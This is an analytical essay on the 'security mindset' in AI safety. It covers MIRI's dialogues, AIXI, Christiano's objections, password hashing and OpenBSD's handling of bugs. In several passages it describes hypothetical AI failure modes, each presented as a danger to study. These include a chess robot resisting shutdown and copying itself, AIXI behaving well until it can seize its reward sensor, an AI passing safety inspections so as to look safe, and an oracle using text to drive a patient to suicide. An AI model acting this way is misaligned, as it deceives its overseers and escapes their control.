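Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. They took 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, and trained the network on 100 of them. It then classified the other 100 perfectly. Guessing would produce that result about once in 10^30 attempts, so the researchers had excellent grounds for thinking the network had learned something. But when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He warned that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. The story illustrates how careful testing can give honest people false confidence,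 but it doesn't show how often that happens.

His other example came from a real, well-meant proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had suggested in 2001 that intelligent machines should feel unconditional love for all humans. They would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then act to produce more of it. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces if its happiness detector counted them as happy people.

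In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that Yudkowsky's example required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a difference even simple neural networks could learn. Yudkowsky's chapter had already partly answered this by explaining that an AI does not receive its code as instructions to check against what the programmer meant. It could understand that the pictures were not people and still make them if the part that set its goals scored them highly. Hibbard's objection therefore works only if that part keeps learning along with the rest. His revised design of 2004 provided for this by using people's expressions of agreement to train the detector, though a machine might then look for easier ways to obtain those expressions.

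In 2012 Yudkowsky published a shorter version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a printed comment by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen thought that warning engineers against philosophical and technical failure was like advising investors to "buy low, sell high", which is indisputable but doesn't tell them what to do. He also asked which kind of engineering Yudkowsky meant, since superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might bring different dangers from AI that grew out of military robots. These are fair criticisms of the chapter as an engineering guide, though they matter less to its argument about intentions, because a maker can be sincere and still choose the wrong goal or misunderstand the system. That establishes the weak reading, but the middle reading also needs evidence of how often sincere makers are wrong, which a possibly invented story and a thought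 experiment cannot provide.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from late 2008, Yudkowsky called good intentions common and cheap. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) gave a further reason why harm would not require bad intentions. He argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they help with almost any goal, including winning at chess.

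### MIRI and the high-assurance engineers

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, brought Schneier's term into the discussion in 2013. In MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, he complained that people writing about AI ethics and safety often asked how a solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail.

His example was a proposal for an AI that only answers questions. It would be very good at prediction, and would reply with whatever text it predicted would achieve the questioner's goal. The proposal fails even though the AI has no body and people are free to ignore it, because the AI chooses its words for their effect on the reader and nothing requires them to be true. Viliam Bur, who took part in the discussion of the proposal, imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will soon die, unavoidably,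 and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would meet the stated goal by ending the disease at no cost, using only text.

Muehlhauser said that MIRI looked for people who found such flaws, but added that there was no sense in being "infinitely skeptical" and that researchers must think in probabilities. This qualification matters because an imaginative critic can find some way for almost any design to fail. Bur's example is strong because the proposal as stated favours the bad answer whenever that answer requires the fewest resources of those that work.

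In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended this approach to three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Muehlhauser compared safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about how the software will behave. Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to come first. He saw a sliding scale, where more technical research would let developers add safety later.

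They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that if someone drew 1,000 good items at random from a barrel, the next would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. But this holds only while the draws come from the same barrel. An AI that became far more intelligent, or rewrote its own code, would be in a situation that none of its tests had covered. The researchers in the tank story made the same mistake when they assumed that a result from one set of photographs would hold for all photographs.

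Amodei asked why an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision system that nobody understood internally. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point, saying he was comfortable with statistical learning for perception but nervous about it for the parts of a system that choose actions or modify the system itself. This concession makes his position more plausible, but it also means developers would need the strictest methods only for some parts of an AI.

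MIRI also consulted engineers who build high-assurance systems, meaning systems for which people need unusually strong evidence of correct behaviour. In 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed Roger Schell, who had tested the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Schell and his colleague Paul Karger had described a compromised compiler ten years before Thompson's lecture. Muehlhauser also interviewed Gerwin Klein, who had led the effort to prove mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating system core, meets its specification.

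MIRI drew on both interviews in a post about preparing for AI that could work in any field. Critics asked how anyone could do useful safety work so long before such a system existed, and the post cites covert channels as a precedent. A covert channel leaks information through something not designed for communication. For example, a program forbidden to send messages can signal a 1 by keeping the processor busy and a 0 by leaving it idle, while another program monitors the processor. Researchers studied such leaks successfully decades before anyone saw one used in practice. This shows that early work can be useful, although those researchers already had the relevant kind of computer to study.

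According to the same post, even a formal proof is only very strong probabilistic evidence, because its assumptions may be wrong. The post adds that, unlike an autopilot, an AI that can model its programmers may work out that passing their safety inspections will help it reach its goals, and so behave in whatever way makes it look safe. A developer who relied on those inspections would feel equally confident whether the AI was safe or not.

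### AIXI and the search for loopholes

Yudkowsky's most detailed account of the mindset before the 2017 dialogues was a page on Arbital, an explanatory website that he helped to start. His main example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. It compares possible plans roughly as follows:

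score of a plan = sum, over all programs that fit the observations, of 2^(−length of program) × total reward that program predicts

It then follows the plan with the highest score. No real computer could do this calculation, but people can reason about what an agent that did it would choose.

AIXI receives its reward as a number through a sensor. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would train it by raising this number when they liked what it did. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the sensor from them.

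As a made-up example, suppose that AIXI expects to run for a million steps and can receive at most 1 unit of reward at each. If it does what its programmers want, they give it 0.9 on average, or 900,000 in total. If it tries to seize the sensor, it gets nothing for 1,000 steps and then, if it succeeds, 1 unit at every remaining step, or 999,000 in total. If failure would leave it with nothing, AIXI makes the attempt once its chance of success is above about 90 per cent, and obeys below that. Its programmers could therefore watch it behave well for years while it was too weak to succeed, and the same goal would lead it to seize the sensor once it was strong enough.

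Yudkowsky stressed that in doing this AIXI would be following its definition exactly, not malfunctioning. He also praised the definition for being precise enough to settle the argument. When someone finds a flaw in an informal proposal, its author can always claim to have meant something else. Hutter had defined AIXI mathematically, so everyone could agree about what followed. However, the result applies to an agent that maximises reward by definition, and researchers still dispute how closely trained models resemble one.

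The second example is a goal that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed at the Singularity Summit. He thought that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art. Science does compress data, because a short law can replace a long table of measurements. But if the AI built devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key, it would improve compression far more than through any scientific discovery. A million encrypted zeros look random and take about a million bits to record. Once the AI has the key, a few hundred bits are enough, and it can repeat the process indefinitely.

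Yudkowsky suggested that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for better ways of meeting the goal than the science and art he already valued. This is a guess about another person's thinking, but the flaw exists whatever caused Schmidhuber to miss it. Yudkowsky's explanation also led him to recommend submitting AI safety schemes to outside experts, who would be more dispassionate, though he did not think everyone should publish every discovery about building advanced AI.

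He expressed the difference between ordinary engineering and security in terms borrowed from mathematical logic:

ordinary engineering: there is a design that works

security: there is a design such that, for every attack, the design survives

The second line is Saltzer and Schroeder's "negative" requirement again. A single bridge that stays up proves the first line, but no number of failed attacks can prove the second. Security is therefore harder both to achieve and to verify. Yudkowsky's metaphor exaggerates the difference, because a bridge must also survive every load that people put on it. But an engineer can limit those loads to, say, 30 tons and build in a safety margin, while an attacker looks for conditions outside the limits the designer assumed.

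The Arbital page describes an imaginary builder who spends a fortune on a machine that performs a dangerous action when given a 20-character password. He puts it inside a fortress and proves mathematically that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer tells him that the password will probably be easy to extract. The program compares the characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can use these delays to find each character in turn. With 95 possible characters, this takes at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out the noise, instead of about 10^39. The builder's proof is correct, but it covers only the content of the machine's replies, not their timing. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on real web servers in 2003.

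Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison with security is limited, because an AI is not an adversary at all if everything goes right, though he called that a large "if". He doubted that people could ever build defences that would hold against a superintelligence, and recommended never being in a position to need them. He argued that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and a bunker should be at most the second. He proposed asking whether an AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If so, its makers had built the wrong AI, however well they had locked it up. This is the position of *Creating Friendly AI* with the scrutiny of cryptographers added.

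Yudkowsky also accepted that most bridges designed in good faith by competent engineers turn out fairly well, but claimed that most ciphers do not. The middle reading depends on whether AI safety is more like designing bridges or designing ciphers. He grouped it with ciphers, but his evidence was a handful of proposals that he had chosen because they had flaws. Cryptographers can count how many entries to an open contest failed, but AI safety had no comparable count in 2016.

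### Christiano's objection about costs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI on mathematical logic, replied in a comment on Arbital. He described his disagreement as fairly mild and agreed that existing approaches to controlling AI had serious problems. But he thought that telling people to adopt the security mindset often implied that attacks would do enough harm to justify the extra work of preventing them. That may be the right comparison in computer security, but he argued that AI researchers were choosing between two ways of failing.

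Some problems would stop anyone from using a safety method at all. For instance, the method might make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, or work only if AI developed in an unlikely way. Other problems were hidden flaws of the kind that the security mindset reveals. Christiano was working mainly on obstacles to use, and MIRI's researchers on hidden flaws. To show that hidden flaws deserved priority, MIRI would have to argue that they made failure practically certain, or that they were much more likely or easier to fix than obstacles to use.

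In an invented example, a method has an 80 per cent chance of being unusable and, if people use it, a 30 per cent chance of a fatal hidden flaw, so its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. Halving the risk that it is unusable raises this to 42 per cent, but halving the risk of a hidden flaw raises it only to 17 per cent. If the chance of a hidden flaw is 99 per cent instead, the method starts with a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Halving the risk that it is unusable then raises this to 0.6 per cent, while halving the risk of a hidden flaw raises it to about 10 per cent. The right priority therefore depends on how likely a fatal hidden flaw is, which cannot be determined from the security mindset alone.

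Christiano did not think MIRI had made the necessary argument. Its attempts relied mostly on predictions about future AI, especially a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that people have little time to correct mistakes. He found those predictions implausible. He preferred to look for workable approaches first and apply the security mindset once researchers understood what was possible. He guessed that this order would also have been right in early cryptography, when people first needed ideas for practical secure communication.

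The history of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, gives him some support. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 without a complete encryption system. Within two years, researchers had published two such systems. Adi Shamir broke the basic version of one, the Merkle–Hellman knapsack, in 1982, while the other, RSA, came into worldwide use. Cryptographers would probably have made slower progress if they had refused to publish anything until they were sure of it.

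But the loss of the knapsack cryptosystem did little harm, because few people depended on it and an alternative already existed. The breaking of Enigma did much more harm to the German forces that relied on it. Christiano's order of work is sensible if developers will discover a hidden flaw while they can still repair it, and much riskier if they can't recover from the first serious failure. His disagreement with MIRI over takeoff speed was largely about which of these to expect.

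His reply doesn't treat a developer's sincerity as evidence of safety, so it doesn't count against the middle reading, but it does count against the strong one. If researchers can find a workable approach first and check it for hidden flaws afterwards, a well-meaning project could begin under leaders who lack the security mindset and bring in people who have it before the system becomes dangerous.

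## November 2017: the first dialogue, on ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital were flaws in particular proposals. In the first of MIRI's two dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he tried to explain why sincere and hard-working designers keep producing such flaws, and what better designers do differently. Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, asks Coral, a computer security professional, why security needs to be a separate subject. She argues that people who build operating systems don't want to let in unauthorised users any more than they want their computers to crash, and asks why one should be so much harder to prevent than the other.

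Amber assumes that designers who want two things equally will be about equally good at achieving them. Coral's reply takes up the rest of the dialogue and amounts to an argument with six premises:

1. A complex system can enter far more states than its designer can examine, and some of those states are harmful.
2. Chance events almost never reach the rarest harmful states, but a process that searches for a particular outcome may.
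3. Such a search can reach states that the designer never imagined, so it is not enough to block the attacks that the designer can imagine.
4. The designer's belief that the system is safe depends on a safety story, a chain of factual assumptions. If one assumption is false, every defence that relies on it can fail at once.
5. Removing an assumption from the story therefore protects the system better than adding more defences that share it.
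6. Finding assumptions and designing them out takes a skill that most programmers lack, including many who are good at imagining attacks.

Coral concludes that people without this skill, including those impressed by their own effort and concern, always fail to secure a system of any complexity. None of the premises is about the designer's wishes. The first five are about systems and the reasoning behind them, and would be true even if the designer didn't care. The sixth is about people, and Coral needs it to reach such a sweeping conclusion.

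### Chance and search

Coral supports the second premise with the one-kilobyte program, which misbehaves on 10^100 of its 2^8000 (about 10^2400) possible inputs. If a computer had tried a billion random inputs every second since the universe began, it would have tried about 4 × 10^26, and the chance that any of them was bad would be less than one in 10^2273.

Amber takes this to mean that programmers face an adversary who may be cleverer than they are. Coral calls that almost right, but says the optimisation matters rather than the adversary. If the program has no harmful states, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

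A commenter on Princeton CITP's post about harmless failures described a program that is very unlikely to fail by chance but can be made to fail by someone looking for a way. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte sequence. The programmer may not bother to check whether the same sequence also occurs inside the attachment, because it is so unlikely to occur there by accident. But if the program builds the sequence from the time of day, a counter and the machine's identification number, someone who knows these can predict the sequence and deliberately put it in a file. By the commenter's estimate, this could raise the chance of a match from one in 2^192 to one in 100.

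AI systems can now do such searches. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that an AI model made by their employer, Anthropic, found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a widely used library for reading video files. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated videos without triggering the fault, which appears only when a single frame has 65,536 separate parts. Real videos use a handful. Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) refers to the "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" in its announcement. But outsiders can check a published fault, and this one fits Coral's premise well. The search also had no malicious purpose, since the researchers were looking for faults to report and repair.

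The gap between chance and search is this large only for very rare states. If one input in a billion made Coral's program misbehave, a billion random inputs a second would reveal the fault almost immediately. Another commenter on the Princeton post, who worked with systems that do many things at once, said that a few billion chance events produce trickier failures than any human adversary.

### Four ways to protect a password file

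The main example in the dialogue is a file containing every user's name and password. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines someone reading it and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral is uncomfortable having to assume that nobody can read the file. The hiding code may have a bug that nobody has noticed because the code is rarely used, or there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses that code.

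Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker may be able to steal the key too. Amber replies that the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key as well and hide that second key somewhere else, and so on up to seven keys. Amber feels this is silly but can't say why.

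Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the seven keys. If these chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that some fault lets the attacker read the whole disk. That fault reveals every key at once, so the risk can't fall below 5 per cent however many keys the programmer hides. Extra keys may even increase the risk. If each of the seven pieces of hiding code has a 1 per cent chance of introducing such a fault, the total chance of a fault rises to about 11.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern.

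Coral's own solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file can't log in by typing a stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again and get something different.

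A computer that hides or encrypts a user's password can still produce the password, so there is always a risk that someone will trick it into doing so. A computer that stores only hashes has nothing to decrypt. The case for its safety no longer relies on the assumption that nobody can read the file, but it now relies on the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash. Cryptographers have publicly attacked the standard hash functions for years, while perhaps only the programmer has ever examined the hiding code.

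Coral would still stop people from reading the file, as a second line of defence in case the hash is broken. She would also add a salt, a different random value combined with each password before hashing, so that two users with the same password have different hashes. But she wants one main defence that she expects to hold without help. She imagines an amateur who encrypts a message with 20 home-made ciphers in turn, hoping that at least one is good. She says the NSA would give the result to an intern, who would break it in an afternoon.

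A commenter under MIRI's dialogue argued that redundancy can itself be a deep defence when the parts are independent. In secret sharing, for example, software splits a key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. If any five of seven people can recover the key, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of them, the attacker gets the key about once in 5,700 attempts. This is compatible with Coral's view, because she objects to backups that fail together. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, applies the same test to cloud computing, where data centres in many regions do not back each other up if one configuration change reaches all of them.

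### Happy innocents and harmless failures

Coral calls people who lack even ordinary paranoia "happy innocents". They picture how their system will work and don't ask how it might fail. If someone asks the inventor of a repeating-key XOR cipher what could go wrong, he may answer that a user who loses the password will never recover the data, because the encryption is too strong. That risk exists only if the cipher works. He wants the cipher to be unbreakable and cannot take the viewpoint of someone who wants to break it.

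His good intentions may be getting in the way. Coral bases this on her professional experience, and she does not know whether such people lack the ability or are afraid to use it. The usual remedy is to have skilled people attack the design. Coral thinks this matters most for happy innocents, since they can't supply the hostile viewpoint themselves.

Ordinary paranoids can take that viewpoint, but Coral thinks they then deal with the attacks that seem most likely and neglect the rest. Her example comes from Edward Felten, the computer scientist who wrote Princeton CITP's post. Companies that sent automatic emails, such as notices of delayed flights, often gave the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, although they did not own donotreply.com. Somebody else registered the domain and began to receive everything sent to that address, including misaddressed messages that bounced. Some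 of these contained bank statements, and others had information about military bases in Iraq.

According to Felten, a company could have avoided this in two ways. It could have thought carefully about what might arrive at the address and realised that some of it would be sensitive. Or it could have decided not to send mail to a stranger's domain, even though doing so looked harmless. Felten says the first approach works only if the company is clever enough, while the second always works. He adds that designers shouldn't rely much on their own cleverness, because somebody else is surely cleverer and more motivated.

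Coral would notice her assumption that returned mail goes nowhere and look for a design that doesn't depend on it. She would ask whether a returned message has to include the original text, and whether the company should be sending this information by unencrypted email at all. She can answer both questions without estimating how likely anyone is to register the domain.

Felten's rule still requires someone to notice that the address belongs to nobody in particular. One commenter on his post thought the senders had assumed people would not reply, so they never considered a failure they could call harmless. A commenter under MIRI's dialogue thought the attack was straightforward and that missing it was a failure of ordinary paranoia. If these commenters are right, the case shows that companies need people who imagine attacks, but it doesn't show that they need Coral's rarer skill.

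Following the rule can also take a lot of time. Changing an email address takes very little, but a large program may have thousands of faults that look harmless, and time spent on them is not available for likelier dangers. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a set of university course notes, starts from the view that perfect security does not exist, so security is about analysing risks. It asks students how to use the mindset without becoming paranoid and seeing the strangest risks everywhere. Amber similarly suggests worrying less about exotic programming errors and more about users who choose "password" as their password. Coral answers that a system facing major governments must withstand both. This is true, but a programmer with limited time still has to decide which to fix first.

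### How OpenBSD treats crashes

Coral's model of good practice is OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. She says they regard any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. A crash doesn't by itself let anyone steal data, but it proves that some of the code does not behave as the developers believed, and they can't be sure what else that code might do.

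OpenBSD's own account is similar. Its auditors look for ordinary bugs and fix them without first proving that an attacker could use them. Sometimes they have learned only months later that a simple mistake they had fixed was exploitable. According to an OpenBSD slide titled *Code Audited for Errors*, it is not worth deciding whether a bug is exploitable. However, OpenBSD's list of patches separates "security fixes" from "reliability fixes", and classes some faults that let an outsider crash a program as reliability fixes. Coral is right that the developers repair such bugs promptly, but wrong that they call them all critical security holes.

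The search that found the FFmpeg fault also produced a good test of her example. Carlini and colleagues report that it uncovered a 27-year-old fault that let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet. The fault combined two mistakes, one typically harmless and the other in code that normal traffic could never reach. Felten had warned about this sort of combination in 2008. According to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the developers corrected the fault with three lines of code and released the patch on 25 March 2026 as a reliability fix.

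OpenBSD's auditors had been examining the system since 1996, and its developers added the faulty feature in 1998, so people working the way Coral recommends had missed it for years. She allows for this by saying that people with the security mindset sometimes fail too. *Development practises*, on the critic's website isopenbsdsecu.re, argues more harshly that simple bugs keep getting past OpenBSD's reviewers, and that defences should eliminate whole classes of bugs instead of targeting imagined attacks. Coral holds a very similar principle, but the critic thinks that OpenBSD, her model project, does not live up to it.

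### Permitting listed actions instead of forbidding them

Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work in almost any field. He had once discussed how to monitor an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess how fast the AI would improve, and that the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself if this exceeds a set amount, until a programmer has checked the result.

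Suppose an AI discovers a dangerous new ability and can use it within a thousandth of a second. An operator who needs ten seconds to press a stop button is 10,000 times too slow. If the AI has to wait for permission before using any new ability, the operator can take as long as needed to decide.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky wants operators to list the methods that an AI may use rather than those it may not. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. Suppose an AI finds 1,000 ways of doing a task, of which 20 are dangerous, and the operator thinks of 15 of the dangerous ones. If she forbids those 15, the AI can still use the other five. If she permits only 100 methods that she has examined and correctly judged safe, it can use none of the dangerous ones. But it also loses 880 safe methods until somebody approves them, and Christiano thought this kind of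 loss might stop developers from using a safety method at all.

The approach also assumes that the AI will recognise when a method is new, that the mechanism that makes it wait will work, and that the operator will understand what she is approving. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might fail for some other reason, but he considers that a better problem than a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

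### Writing down the safety story

When Amber asks how someone could learn the deeper skill, Coral gives her an exercise and warns that it probably won't work. The exercise is to write down the story that her belief in a system's security depends on, check that it includes every factual assumption, and ask whether she really believes each one.

Amber begins with the assumption that the login system keeps out attackers. Coral rejects this because it amounts to assuming that the design succeeds. She also rejects "Nobody can guess the password", because it amounts to assuming that the attacker fails. Amber then tries saying that the password is too hard to guess, that it has "high-enough" entropy, and that its entropy is "sufficient". Coral rejects these too, because how much is enough depends on what the designer wants to happen.

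Coral's replacement is two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice from 2^50 possibilities, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A trillion guesses would cover less than 0.1 per cent of them. Coral then divides the second statement into three simpler ones: the system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attacker continues for less than a month, and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections allow roughly 780 billion guesses, which is less than a trillion.

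A person who wants the system to stay secure and a person who wants to break it may disagree about whether a password is strong enough. They can still agree that it has 50 bits of entropy, or investigate whether an attacker could open more than 300,000 connections. When a designer says "enough", she mixes her confidence with the facts, and outsiders can't tell how much of each they are getting. If she drops the word, they can check her claims without knowing how confident she is. On the middle reading, outsiders should ask for claims of this kind.

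The exercise also exposes a weakness in Coral's own story. A former security consultant pointed out in a comment on MIRI's dialogue that a thief who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computer, where the login system can't slow him down. At a billion guesses a second, he would make a trillion in less than 17 minutes and try all 2^50 possibilities in 13 days. The consultant considered passwords with less than 45 bits of entropy compromised in this situation and thought users with less than 80 bits should feel uncomfortable.

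Coral had recommended hashing to keep the system secure even if somebody read the disk, but her limit of a trillion guesses holds only if nobody does. A programmer can reduce the problem by choosing a deliberately slow hash. At 10,000 guesses a second, the same search would take about 3,600 years. Coral offered her numbers only as an illustration, but the consultant's objection shows why she wanted assumptions stated as numbers. The flaw would have been much harder to see if she had written that attackers could not make "enough" guesses.

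Yudkowsky explains at the end that he was trying to do the same exercise for AI. He wanted to get beyond statements like "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone", which describes the hoped-for result and gives no reason to expect it. His proposed replacement is about training. The behaviour of a neural network depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer repeatedly changes the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces a measure of error called the loss. Some combinations of weights would produce a system that works out how to kill its programmers. The developer therefore needs to believe two things:

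- Training with loss L only ever produces weights in a region Q, where all weights have properties P.
- No weights with properties P would produce a system that works out how to kill its programmers.

Either belief could be false while the other is true, and a researcher would test one by studying training and the other by studying the properties. But Yudkowsky admits that even this version contains too much goal-laden language, and he doesn't say what L, Q or P are. He names no measurable property of a network's weights that could be used like the entropy of a randomly generated password, which anyone can calculate.

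A developer who tried the exercise honestly might therefore be unable to finish it. She would learn that she had not yet found good grounds for calling her system safe, though this would not show that it was dangerous. Safety cases, which later writers proposed for AI, similarly require developers to write down their reasoning, but for other people to review.

### A difference of kind or of degree

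Amber objects several times that hashing a password looks like the same sort of idea as hiding it, only cleverer. Coral replies that real categories are often fuzzy, but that the two ideas seem to her to come from different kinds of thinking. She compares websites that require a password to have a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark with websites that measure the password's entropy. The first sort accepts "rA1nbow!", a common word with predictable changes, but rejects four plain words, even though four words chosen at random from a list of 2,048 have 44 bits of entropy. She guesses that whoever popularised the first rule was thinking differently from whoever thought of measuring entropy.

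A commenter under MIRI's dialogue, who had recently taken a university computer security class, suggested a simpler explanation. Checking for a number is much easier to program than measuring entropy, and programmers mostly want to finish the feature. The commenter thought that ordinary paranoia and the security mindset were probably points on a continuum. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, while one might expect two if people either had the ability or lacked it. Coral offers no measurements, so the scores add some evidence, but it is weak because an exam may mostly test memorisation, and two overlapping groups can also produce a single peak.

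The commenter also blamed most insecure software on organisations that don't practise even ordinary paranoia. One former employer hired expensive consultants after a serious data breach but then skipped a basic step that would have prevented the same fault from recurring. At another, attackers got in because an engineer had used the standard command for displaying text instead of a safer version, a mistake that a simple search of the code would have found. The commenter said that programmers don't get promoted for quietly preventing an attack. If the commenter is right, a well-meaning company could become much more secure by rewarding routine checks, without having to find anyone with an unusual mind.

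Some readers told Schneier that any competent engineer studies failure. One commenter on Princeton CITP's post went further, saying he models failures as if they were deliberate attacks, even when there is no attacker, because he thought that was the best way to make a system reliable.

The former consultant's comment suggests that defences, too, vary by degree. He called the standard way of handling passwords on the internet "horrible", even when the server stores only salted hashes, because users still send the password itself to the website. It may leak from the website's memory, and a fake website can collect it. He described methods that let users prove they know a password without sending it. Coral's example of a deep solution still assumes that users can safely send their passwords, and these methods would remove that assumption.

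A system's safety either depends on a given assumption or does not, but a programmer can remove that dependence without any rare talent by using a standard hashing library. The difference between hiding a password and hashing it is therefore good support for Coral's advice about removing assumptions, but not for her claim that people without the mindset always fail, which requires a difference between people as well as between designs.

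Coral's own advice to ordinary paranoids weakens that claim further. She asks them to learn the standard deep ideas, have a professional check their reasoning, and then listen. A well-meaning team could do this without having the security mindset, if its leaders recognised that they needed help.

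## November 2017: the second dialogue, on well-meaning founders

Yudkowsky's second dialogue moves from designs to the people in charge of them. Amber returns two days later to ask Coral about a company she has invested in, which has raised $100 million to build merchant drones. Its head, Mr. Topaz, is the founder who says that of course the drones won't give money to just anyone. He means well. He hopes the drones will help countries with weak markets grow, and he fears that someone else will build them first and use them for bad purposes. He has told his investors that he is very concerned about the ethics of drone safety and has had many long conversations about it over lunch.

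Topaz has made real advances in drone technology, but his company plans to start thinking about security and the law only once it has a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber defends the delay, arguing that a security plan for an unfinished system would probably be wrong. Coral replies that every start-up's plan turns out to be wrong, but founders still need a plan because writing it shows them which of their beliefs to test first and helps them notice when one has failed. The safety story in the first dialogue has the same purpose.

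Amber takes Topaz's fear of a competitor as a sign that he can worry about the right things, but Coral disagrees. A founder who fears a rival is imagining a bad person with working drones, but to make his own drones secure, he has to imagine them doing something he never intended. The fear also makes him unwilling to do anything that would slow him down, so this good intention probably makes his drones less secure.

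Coral concludes that the project is hopeless. She relies on five claims: that security skill is separate from intelligence, that people who lack it cannot recognise it in others, that an adviser without authority changes nothing, that secure development takes much longer, and that visible concern misleads investors.

### Whether the skill is separate from intelligence

Coral says that neither general intelligence nor programming ability guarantees even ordinary paranoia. As evidence, she points to the internet, which she thinks would be far more secure if bright programmers usually had that skill.

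Bright programmers might also write insecure software because nobody has taught them to do better. Schneier's *Software Developers and Security* reports a survey in which, as Coral would expect, 68 per cent of security professionals thought that fewer than half of developers could spot vulnerabilities late in a project. But nearly 70 per cent of developers said they had to write secure code with little guidance or help. Both figures measure only opinions, which are consistent with a shortage of training as well as a shortage of talent. A researcher would have to give equally able programmers the same training and incentives, and see whether large differences remained, to tell the two apart.

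One reader of MIRI's dialogue used Yudkowsky's history to question whether the security mindset is inborn. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began as a project to build a self-improving AI without regard for safety, so he had not seen the danger at once. If people are born with or without the mindset, the reader argued, then Yudkowsky doesn't have it. Someone else replied that a person who makes a security error may still have the mindset. That is true, but Yudkowsky has described years of overconfidence that he later overcame.

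Philip Zimmermann devised an easily broken cipher as a student and later created PGP, which also suggests that a clever programmer can lack the skill and then acquire it. A defender of the dialogue, who had discussed it with Yudkowsky before publication, agreed that it gave little evidence that the mindset is often untrainable. So Coral is probably right that intelligence is not enough, but she has not shown that intelligent people can't learn the mindset.

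### Recognising the skill in other people

Coral doubts that Topaz, if he lacks the skill, could hire someone who has it. Her reason comes from Paul Graham, a programmer and start-up investor. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) argued that a company can't make beautiful products simply by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste can't tell which designers are great. He called this the design paradox. Coral thinks Samsung, for example, could not hire another Steve Jobs because its executives would choose a man in a suit who was good at imitating him.

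She thinks the same happens in security. A manager with only ordinary paranoia would struggle to tell a deep adviser from a shallow one, and a manager without even that might choose someone who merely talks a lot about risk. *The 18 Mistakes That Kill Startups* (Graham, 2006) describes a similar problem in the online shopping companies of the 1990s. Many had founders from business who couldn't tell good programmers from bad, and Graham thought bad programmers had killed most of the start-ups that failed. He had no solution, because a founder who wants a good programmer's help with hiring has to recognise a good programmer first.

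Graham also thought that people's confidence in their ability to recognise good design is uncorrelated with that ability, or perhaps negatively correlated. If the same is true of security, outsiders can learn as little from a founder's confidence in his chosen expert as from his confidence in his product.

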